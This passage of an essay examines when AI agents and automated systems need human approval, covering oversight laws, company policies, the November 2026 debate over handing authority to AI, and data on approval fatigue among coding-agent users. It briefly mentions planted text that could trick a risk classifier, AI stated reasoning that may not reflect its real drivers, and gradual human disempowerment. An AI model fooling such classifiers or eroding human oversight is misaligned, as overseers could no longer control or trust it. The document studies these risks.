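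Taken literally, a rule that every irreversible action needs approval would cover routine order confirmations, because nobody can unsend them. If one confirmation in a thousand is wrong and sorting it out takes ten minutes, checking each one saves at most 0.001 × 10 minutes, or 0.6 seconds, on average, which is less than the time it takes to click. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, rate reversibility and impact separately, which makes it easier to let such messages through without approval. They warn that coarse ratings block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

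AWS tries to account for context by combining the type of action and the data it affects with signals such as unusual frequency or time of day. It advises against leaving the final classification to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, since planted text could cause the model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. Fixed rules avoid this risk, but someone has to update them when, for example, the company moves its backups.

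AWS also recommends that a request nobody answers go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. This works for the retailer's emails, which can wait until Monday without harm. In the case of the intruder at three in the morning, blocking the agent would let the copying continue, so the company has to decide beforehand to let the agent disconnect the database without asking.

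## Why some decisions are kept for people

Under the last section's test, an agent should wait for approval when the harm a person's check would prevent outweighs the check's drawbacks. An AI that made almost no mistakes would rarely have to wait. Yet many people would object if such an AI sent defendants to prison, even if its sentences were better than a judge's. People give four main reasons for keeping a decision with a person, and only one depends mostly on how accurate the AI is.

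### Catching the AI's errors

The most familiar argument is that a person should have the final say because every AI makes mistakes. A person who checks its work will notice some of them, and she will prevent more harm by overruling bad decisions than she causes by overruling good ones.

The premise about overruling often fails. In the experiments described earlier, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collects similar evidence from public agencies. US judges frequently override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raises detention rates, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London made the opposite mistake, judging a facial recognition system's matches correct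 three times as often as they were. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, so the premise can hold, and an agency has to test whether it does.

If the AI were more accurate than any person, this argument would mostly fail. It would still hold where the person knows something the AI doesn't, or where the world has changed since anyone measured the AI's accuracy. For example, an experienced clerk might recognize a new kind of fraud before anyone updates the software. That is a reason to send her the unusual claims, but not every claim.

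### Someone has to answer for it

When a decision does serious harm, someone should have to explain it and accept the blame. Software can't do that, since it has nothing to lose if a court fines it. It is also unfair to blame a person for something she couldn't control, so on this argument a person must control the decision.

Making an AI more accurate does little to settle who is responsible for its mistakes. If an AI chose a fatal drug dose only once in a million cases, the patient's family would still want to know who was responsible. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses the fear that autonomous weapons will create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held to account for a war crime or a fatal accident.

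One objection is that a company can answer for its software without an employee deciding each case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An insurer could compensate every customer it wrongly refused, and the executive who chose the system could answer for that choice. On this view, a person must still be responsible, but does not necessarily have to approve each output.

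Adding an approver can make accountability worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how the nearest operator gets blamed for failures they could hardly control. She compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the operator protects the technology instead of the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but they had to take over suddenly, in confusing conditions, from automation that had left them little practice at flying by hand.

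The reviewer with 72 seconds per record is in a similar position. If she approves the deletion of the younger Peter Novak's record, her signature makes it easy to blame her and forget whoever set the pace.

### Reasons and an appeal

An institution that takes away someone's money, medical care or liberty owes that person an explanation. The explanation is of little use unless they can dispute it before someone with the power to change the decision. Settling the dispute may require weighing circumstances nobody foresaw, and some argue that this takes human judgment.

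Green relates this to the difference between rules and standards. A rule might stop a claimant's benefits after two missed appointments, while a standard might stop them only if the claimant missed both "without good reason", so that an official can make an exception for someone who was in the hospital. Rules are more consistent and standards more flexible, and there is no objectively correct balance between them.

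The premise about human judgment is the weakest. Green describes algorithms as following fixed rules, which fairly described the risk scores agencies used in 2021. A current language model can read the claimant's letter and recognize that a hospital stay is a good reason. It may also explain a refusal more patiently than an overworked official, although Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an AI's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove its actions. An institution could also give a second AI the power to reverse the first one's decisions.

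People would still have a right to reasons and an appeal even if the AI were very accurate. If it got 99.9 percent of a million decisions right, a thousand people would still need a way to have wrong decisions corrected. Whether a person must hear the appeal is a harder question. Green cites research in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanizing. Someone who thinks that people owe each other a hearing won't accept a better machine as a substitute, though someone who cares only about getting the right result probably should accept it. In either case, the argument for having a person hear appeals is stronger than the argument for having a person involved in every first decision.

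### Keeping the ability to change course

Decisions to hand things over to AI may each be sensible, but together they can leave people without the skills, jobs and institutions they would need to take control back. If things then go badly, or people come to want something else, it may be too late to change course. So society should keep some decisions for people even where an AI would decide better.

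*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control to AI without a sudden takeover. As AI replaces human labor and thinking, it can weaken the ways people influence the economy and the state, including voting and consumer choice. For example, a government has a strong reason to listen to its citizens when it needs their work and taxes, but less reason if AI produces most of the wealth. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a similar fear, that people will "intentionally or accidentally" cede control of the future to far more capable systems.

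This is the last section's option value applied to a whole society, and like any option it has a downside. Suppose that letting AI make certain medical decisions would prevent 10,000 deaths a year. Waiting ten years would then mean 100,000 preventable deaths, in return for protection against a danger of unknown size. That is a very large loss, and anyone who favors the delay should be able to say what it would achieve.

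Approving individual outputs may also do little to preserve the option. A hospital could have physicians click "approve" for ten years and then discover that none of them can work without the software. The hospital would do better to have some physicians regularly practice without the software and to make sure it can change suppliers or switch the system off. Greater accuracy doesn't weaken this argument and may strengthen it, because people will hand over more as AI improves.

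### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that people should control the use of lethal force but not on what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for such control.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. An insurer's system fails this condition if the company wants to pay every valid fire claim but the software refuses those with handwritten receipts. The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who can understand what the system can do and her own responsibility for it. The insurer's system fails this condition if nobody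 who built, bought or runs the software understands it well enough to answer for the refusals.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Some participants in the weapons debate do insist that an operator decide shortly before every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that being present isn't enough, since a person might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They also mention a 2016 crash that killed a man in the driver's seat of a car in autonomous mode, after the car mistook a white truck for part of the sky.

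It is hard to audit whether software responds to moral reasons. Where an organization relies on a reviewer for control, it can at least check her working conditions:

| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| Information | Can she open the original evidence, or does she see only the AI's summary? |
| Time | How long does a careful review take, and does she have that long for each case? |
| Competence | How often is she right on cases with known answers, without the AI? |
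| Authority | If she refuses, does the action stop, or can someone overrule her without looking at the case? |
| No penalty for refusing | Do reviewers who refuse more often, with good reason, get worse ratings, pay or shifts? |

A reviewer needs all five conditions. Time and expertise won't help if her manager reverses every refusal, or if she loses her bonus for falling behind. Even with all five, she can still make worse decisions than the AI, so the organization also has to measure her results.

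### When a required check makes things worse

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency can avoid the restriction by adding someone who approves everything. Another 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, which helps only if they use it well. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

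Green's more serious charge is that these policies legitimize flawed systems. The supreme courts of Indiana, in *Malenchik*, and Wisconsin, in *Loomis*, allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges could decide how much weight to give them. Allegheny County likewise defended its child welfare algorithm by pointing to its workers' discretion. If people don't reliably correct the errors, this reassurance is false, and the agency and the software vendor can shift the blame to the official who made the final decision. If a human check had not been promised, a court might have examined more closely whether the score was good enough to use.

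Green presents convincing evidence that a person's presence alone doesn't make a system safe. It is harder to know how often agencies buy software because human oversight is promised, since an agency short of money might have bought the same software anyway.

Mitchell and colleagues add that supervising agents erodes the skills needed to supervise them. They apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. Experienced programmers, for example, often assume that an agent's plan accurately describes what it will do. If developers train later models on people's approvals, careless approvals could also teach those models that bad actions are fine. The paper relies mainly on other people's research, much of it about older automation and chatbots, so it is better evidence that the danger is plausible than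 of how fast agents erode skills.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend supporting human overseers rather than removing them. They want developers to add pauses at important points and help people catch up on what the agent has done, and they want employers to rotate overseers and maintain their skills.

Green would put the main safeguard before deployment. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This could stop a bad system before it harms thousands of people, which someone reviewing one case at a time is poorly placed to do. But a review before deployment can't anticipate every individual circumstance, such as a claimant missing an appointment because they are in the hospital.

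An appeal can deal with a claimant's case, but only after the decision has gone against her. Green warns that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that a remedy can take a long time. If a system wrongly refuses 1,000 claims and 100 of the claimants appeal successfully, 900 errors remain. The agency would have to audit a random sample of refusals to learn about them.

### Four decisions

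An **insurance denial** must be more than accurate, because the customer is entitled to know the reason and contest the decision. For a dented car, an automated refusal with clear reasons and a quick appeal may be enough, since a late payment repairs most of the harm. For urgent surgery, an appeal could come too late, so a competent person should review the refusal before it takes effect, or the insurer should pay while the dispute continues. Approvals need much less protection, because customers rarely contest them.

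It isn't clear what it would mean for an AI to choose prison sentences more accurately than any judge. COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case, predicts how likely a defendant is to be arrested within two years, but even a perfect prediction wouldn't settle how much punishment the crime deserves. The court has time for a hearing, nobody can give back years in prison, and the defendant is owed reasons from someone who can answer for them. These are strong reasons for a judge to decide the sentence, but they don't show that the judge will use the score well, so a court should also ask whether to use it at all.

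Whether a person should approve each drug dose depends largely on how often the dose must be decided. A pharmacist can spend a few minutes on a large dose of chemotherapy, where an error may be fatal. If the software calculates better than she does, she should spend that time checking the inputs, such as whether someone entered the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms. A physician can't approve every change made by an insulin pump that adjusts the dose every few minutes, but can set the pump's limits beforehand, and the patient can agree to the treatment as a whole.

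**Automatic emergency braking** can't wait for the driver's permission. At 50 kilometers per hour, a car travels about 14 meters a second, so if the driver took a second and a half to answer, the car would travel about 21 meters before it began to brake. The system is meant for moments when the driver hasn't reacted, so asking her would defeat its purpose. It can also brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision, so engineers have to decide how certain it must be before it brakes, and regulators can test it before it goes on sale. This can satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, as long as the system brakes for what a driver would want to avoid and an engineer who understands it can answer for its failures.

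### The November 2026 dispute

In late November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how far such handovers should go. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more intelligent than people). According to Mills's unnamed sources, some employees believe that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Supporters of this view give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers. If an AI makes fewer errors than a person, the error-catching argument becomes a reason to remove the person.

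Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He objected that Axios had blurred the line between AI governing society and AI completing a task, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling AI governing society "a terrible idea". He described his view of AI completing tasks as "mixed", giving the examples of driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. An Anthropic spokesperson had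 already told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording. The Axios headline used the phrase "surrendering human free will", but the article attributed to Anthropic employees a narrower view about some decisions. Amodei rejected the broad claim, but he was speaking for himself, so his employees may think differently. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

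Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had spoken up for human control earlier that month without naming Anthropic. Wang said that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraints, and urged the industry to leave its "default path". Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", according to Castro. He also said that asking people to give up "all agency and control and voice" in exchange for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch", The Straits Times reports.

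Amodei and Altman reject handing society over to AI in almost the same words. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports Amodei's complaint that some rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He has a point, since neither Altman nor Wang, as quoted, names a decision that his company's products must leave to a person. Amodei was a little more specific. He said it wouldn't be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he didn't say how much autonomy would be too much.

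Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer Amodei's support for a handover to AI from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that Amodei wants AI to answer to democratic processes while he builds machines to replace people, which nobody voted for. That objection applies equally to Altman and Wang, whose companies are also trying to build superintelligence.

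## Laws and company rules that require a human decision

Laws and company policies already require human involvement in some decisions, whereas the executives who argued in November 2026 about handing authority to AI were mostly talking about the future. Depending on the rule, a person may have to decide the case, review what the AI proposed, or only be available if someone objects to what the AI has already done. Several of the best-known rules don't apply yet.

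### Refusing to pay for treatment

US doctors need approval from the patient's health insurer, called prior authorization, before giving many treatments. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers eye AI laws amid warnings from the White House* (2026) explains that patients who go ahead without it may have to pay the whole bill, and that insurers have used computers for years to screen requests. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 61 percent of physicians were concerned that insurers' use of AI was increasing denials, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether denials actually increased, but many state legislators share the physicians' concern.

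Here is how California's law compares with four that states passed in 2026:

| State | Limit on AI | Who acts on a denial | What the review requires | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | May not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed professional competent in the clinical issues decides | Considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Yes, since January 1, 2025 |
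| Washington | May not be the sole means to deny, delay or modify care | A licensed professional decides | The same as in California | Yes, since June 11, 2026 |
| Iowa | May not be the sole basis to deny, delay or downgrade a request | A physician in a similar specialty decides, or another clinician if a non-physician made the request | Specific written reasons, signed by the reviewer | The limit on AI since July 1, 2026; the reviewer rule from January 1, 2027 |
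| Utah | No one may rely solely on another source's recommendation | Someone who knows the condition, or who consults a specialist, decides | Independent medical judgment, with one exception | No, from January 1, 2027 |
| Georgia | May not issue a denial before a person's review | A reviewer, with a clinician taking part | Not specified | No, from January 1, 2027 |

A ban on using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial is weaker than a requirement that a physician exercise her own clinical judgment. An insurer can satisfy the ban by having a physician click "agree" on whatever the AI recommends, which is the loophole Green found in similar rules for government agencies. Clicking "agree" doesn't satisfy the requirement unless she has formed her own view of the case.

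Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* contains two kinds of rule that start at different times. The first lets insurers use AI for an initial review but bans it as the sole basis for a denial. It took effect on July 1, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). The second, stronger rule covers requests made from January 1, 2027. It requires a physician trained to treat the patient's condition to make the decision and sign the reasons, and a different reviewer to handle any appeal.

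The California statute, in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), forbids insurers' software to deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity, whether or not anything else supports the denial. The Kansas researchers describe it more narrowly, as a restriction on using AI as the sole means to deny care. The insurer must also give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision, so the doctor can ask what that person read. Texas went further in 2025. According to the Kansas researchers, insurers there may use AI only for administrative support and fraud detection, and not to make adverse decisions about medical necessity.

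Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) allows only a licensed professional to deny a request as medically unnecessary. It gives insurers more room to use AI when delaying or modifying a request, requiring only that AI not be the sole means of doing so.

Utah's wording best addresses rubber-stamping. The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) requires the person who denies care to use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations "from any other source", which includes a contractor or colleague as well as an AI. Someone who is unfamiliar with the patient's condition and consults a specialist about it doesn't have to exercise independent judgment, but still can't rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

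It would be hard to prove that a reviewer's judgment wasn't independent. An insurer could produce some evidence about this by having the reviewer record an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, as in the earlier proposal for reading mammograms.

Georgia's *Senate Bill 444* bars AI from issuing an insurance denial until a person has conducted a review in which a "clinical peer" participates, and AI may not supersede that peer's judgment. The law doesn't specify what the peer has to read or do. Georgia has required clinical peers to review denials since 2021, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, so the law's main effect is to make clear that an insurer can't skip the peer by using AI.

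Some secondary sources get details of these laws wrong. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, call Georgia's bill SB 544, but the official text is numbered 444. BillTrack50's *GA SB444* (2026) lists the bill as enacted on May 5. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan also date Washington's law March 26, but the certified copy records the governor's approval on March 23.

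None of the five reviewer rules sets a minimum review time, but the laws set deadlines for the insurer. Washington allows three calendar days for an ordinary electronic request and one for an urgent one. If the insurer employs too few physicians, the deadline pushes them to rush their reviews, like the reviewer who had 72 seconds per record.

Many older Americans choose private Medicare Advantage plans in place of the government's own Medicare coverage. Under a federal rule in effect since January 2024, these plans may use AI in coverage decisions, but a decision about medical necessity must rest on the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or other suitable professional must review it.

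### Why approvals usually need no signature

Nearly all of these laws let AI approve a request without a person, and approvals are what most insurers want to automate. According to the Kansas researchers, a 2025 report by US insurance regulators found that 68 percent of the companies selling individual major medical insurance were using AI to approve prior authorizations or exploring it, but only 12 percent were using or exploring it for denials.

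Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's prior authorization bill, cited the volume of requests as a reason to let AI process and approve them (Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall prior authorization bill heard in House committee* (2026)). She argued that "only physicians should have the power" to deny requests, because they have sworn to do no harm (Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026)). Georgia's sponsor, Kay Kirkpatrick, who is a doctor, said that if an insurer is going to deny treatment, "there has to be a human in the process" (WGAU Radio's *Georgia moves to keep humans involved in AI healthcare decisions*).

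It makes sense to require a physician's decision for denials but not for approvals. An approval gives the patient what her own doctor asked for, so a physician has already judged the case, and a second would mostly add delay. If the AI wrongly approves a scan, the insurer pays for it and so has a strong reason to improve the software. The patient bears most of the harm from a wrong denial, and she can't improve the software.

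Wrong approvals raise premiums and can expose patients to treatment they didn't need. The one-sided rule may also bias the reviewer. If software approves all the easy requests, she sees only those it wouldn't approve, and she may come to treat each one as a likely denial before she opens the file.

A few rules don't fit the pattern. Silverboard and colleagues describe an Indiana law, in effect since July 2026, that bars insurers from reducing a claim based on AI alone and bars hospitals from using AI to submit claims unless the provider or a billing professional reviews them. Utah runs a pilot program in which AI renews certain routine prescriptions for chronic conditions by itself. A renewal also gives the patient what a doctor once ordered, but a wrong approval here could hurt her, for example if the drug no longer suits her.

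### When a score counts as the decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a more general rule. Article 22, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions usually include refusing someone a loan but don't include recommending a film.

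Companies may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. In these cases the AI may decide first and an employee has to step in only if the person asks, so a human may never look at the case of someone who doesn't object.

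The word "solely" raises the same problem as "sole basis" in Iowa. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply the software's output. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's automated deactivation of their accounts. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but the court found that their involvement was hardly more than symbolic.

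A case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, extended the rule to companies that only supply a score. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score, and she asked the agency to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

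The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but not from SCHUFA, which did. The court closed this gap by looking at who had real authority over the decision, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, rather than who formally issued it.

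But it leaves open how strongly the bank must rely on the score. As with the two insurance clerks earlier, a high agreement rate wouldn't prove that loan officers were rubber-stamping. A bank could better show that its staff really decide by pointing to cases where they departed from the score for good reasons.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new version would list the circumstances in which companies may make fully automated decisions, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also specify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make the contract exception much easier to use. A bank, for example, could no longer lose it just because a loan officer was available. The right to human intervention would remain. Companies must follow the existing Article 22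 unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt the proposal.

### The AI Act's duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or set health insurance prices. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 14 mostly requires what Baum and Laux call someone "on the loop", who oversees the system but doesn't have to make or approve each decision.

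Article 14 requires that the overseer be able, as far as is appropriate for the system, to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Unusually for a law, it mentions automation bias by name, and it requires that overseers be enabled to stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on the output. This is sensible but probably not enough, since training didn't fully protect the physicians in the trial that Sánchez described.

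The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in policing and border control where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. The second confirmation helps only if that person looks at the images before hearing the first person's opinion.

Another article of the Act requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of the earlier checklist for meaningful control, but the article sets no minimum time for each case.

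Companies don't have to comply with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems yet. The duties for most of these systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. For now, a European who is refused a loan by software has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

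### The use of force

The US military's rule on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each target. Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander can exercise that judgment by choosing where and when to switch a weapon on, and what it may attack. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them.

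Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control that decision in both countries. Their political statement is not a treaty and gives neither side a way to check the other's systems.

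### From "decisions" to "actions"

AI companies also tell their customers when to involve a person. From October 29, 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) banned the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The policy listed 13 areas, including housing, employment, credit, insurance and medicine, but didn't define a high-stakes decision. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, shows this wording still in place in late July 2026.

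The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on November 20, 2026 and replaces "decisions" with "actions". It defines these to include "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps" that materially affect a person's "rights" or their "safety, access to essential services, or other consequential interests". The list of areas is nearly the same, but the words "such as" now introduce it, so the areas listed are only examples.

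The new wording suits agents better. Suppose an agent files a customer's insurance claim with the wrong accident date. The old rule arguably didn't apply, because the agent hasn't decided whether the insurer should pay, but the submission could still cost the customer her money. The retailer's cleanup of duplicate customer records is probably not high-stakes under the same definition, since Peter Novak loses only his order history. An agent doing the same job with a hospital's patient records would need human review.

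OpenAI doesn't define "human review", and its policy doesn't specify who must do it, what reviewers must know, or whether they must review each action beforehand. A company could try to comply by checking a sample of actions each week, which would be too late to stop an irreversible one. OpenAI may also grant particular partners exceptions to some of its restrictions. Military, intelligence and police customers need OpenAI's approval in advance and must preserve human judgment and accountability over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force.

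OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) sets slightly different rules for users of the company's own agent. Users may not make automated decisions in sensitive areas without human "involvement", which could mean less than review. But they may not automate stock trades or other investments, and the page lists no exception for users who approve each trade.

The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 required human review when a business used Claude for advice or decisions that directly affected consumers in fields such as law, health care, insurance or finance. A qualified professional in that field had to review the result before it became final or reached the consumer, and the business had to disclose that it was using AI. These requirements applied only to consumer-facing uses, not to dealings between businesses.

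### What OpenAI tells its models about side effects

In addition to usage policies for customers, OpenAI has guidance for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025). The October 2025 version includes a section on side effects, such as spending money, sending emails or deleting files. While doing its task, a model should minimize side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and prefer approaches that are easy to reverse. Before taking an irreversible step, it should try to limit the damage from a failure, for example by making a backup or doing a trial run.

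In an example close to the retailer's job, a user asks the model to unsubscribe him from newsletters he doesn't read and delete old promotional emails. The model is supposed to show him the list of newsletters first and suggest archiving the emails instead of deleting them. This is better than asking "Delete 3,000 emails?" because he can get archived emails back, so his approval matters less.

Under OpenAI's guidance, the user and the model are supposed to agree on a scope beforehand, including which side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop and ask. A person doesn't have to approve every irreversible action. For example, if a user lets the model spend up to $4,000 on a business trip, it could then book nonrefundable flights without asking again. OpenAI warns against scopes so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, since they may get into the habit of confirming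 everything.

Users and developers can't override these sections, but a model may still not follow them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's released models don't yet fully match the Model Spec, and describes the guidance on side effects as considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly and well. A model can misjudge that balance. An approval step in the surrounding software would still stop the deletion, so it is a better safeguard for actions that must wait. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in August 2026, and the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't mention side effects.

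### Who enforces the rules

A company that uses OpenAI's models to reject tenants could tell OpenAI that an employee reads every rejection, and OpenAI would have trouble checking. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says that OpenAI looks for violations using automated tools, user reports and its own reviewers. These methods work better for forbidden content, which OpenAI can see, than for a missing review at a customer's company. When OpenAI finds a violation, it can warn the customer or limit or close their account, and the customer can appeal. The page doesn't give the number of customers penalized for skipping human review.

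State regulators have more power to examine an insurer's practices. California can impose a penalty for each violation of its law. Washington's insurance commissioner can audit how insurers use AI, and The National Law Review reports that insurers there must disclose the percentage of their denials made with the help of AI. Iowa's commissioner can suspend a review company's authority to review requests if the company shows a pattern of violations. Utah's and Georgia's laws don't apply yet, so nobody has enforced them.

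Washington's figure will measure how often AI is used in denials, but not whether physicians review the cases themselves. An insurer could report that AI aided 60 percent of its denials whether its physicians had read every file or none. It would be more useful to know how often physicians approved requests that the AI had recommended refusing, and how often patients won on appeal.

In a class action filed in 2023, patients allege that UnitedHealthcare used an AI model to override the judgment of doctors treating elderly patients, even though the company knew the model was usually wrong. In February 2025 a federal court in Minnesota let part of the case go ahead, including the claim for breach of contract, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The court also excused the patients from completing Medicare's appeals process before suing, because the delay could have caused many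 of them irreparable harm.

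## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Programmers provide the best evidence on what happens when people must approve every action, because a coding agent may ask them for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic has an interest in what the figures show because it also makes the automated reviewer that now replaces most of these requests by default.

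### How one "yes" becomes many

In Claude Code's manual mode, the program pauses before most commands and shows a short description, such as "Run the test suite", above the command. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can answer "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again" or "No", and can usually attach a comment. If she refuses and explains why, the agent receives her reason and continues working, but if she refuses without a comment, it stops.

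Choosing "Don't ask again" gives the agent standing permission. For a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), the permission also applies to later sessions in the same project. One rule can cover many commands, because an asterisk stands for any text. For example, "git log *" lets the agent look through a project's history, but "git *" lets it run any command in git, the program that stores that history, including commands that discard work. The prompt offers only narrow rules, but users can write broad ones.

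Each standing permission saves clicks on something the user has approved many times, so it seems reasonable when she grants it. After a few months, the agent may be able to run almost any command without her approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands to run without approval. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program, which is practically the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

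Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approval prompts about 20 percent of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40 percent of the time. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have probably moved from approving each step to watching the agent work.

### Why people stop reading

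Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents before starting work. Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every prompt if dangerous commands were rare, so the 97 percent alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The two rates also aren't quite comparable, since a user may reject a plan just to have the agent revise it. Still, a plan is probably easier to review, because it is written in ordinary language and comes up once, while a permission prompt may show an obscure command and be the fortieth that day.

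Fewer than half of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues (47.7 percent) said that they read permission requests carefully. 20.6 percent said that they approved requests by default, and 33.6 percent said that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee objected that careful approval would defeat the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

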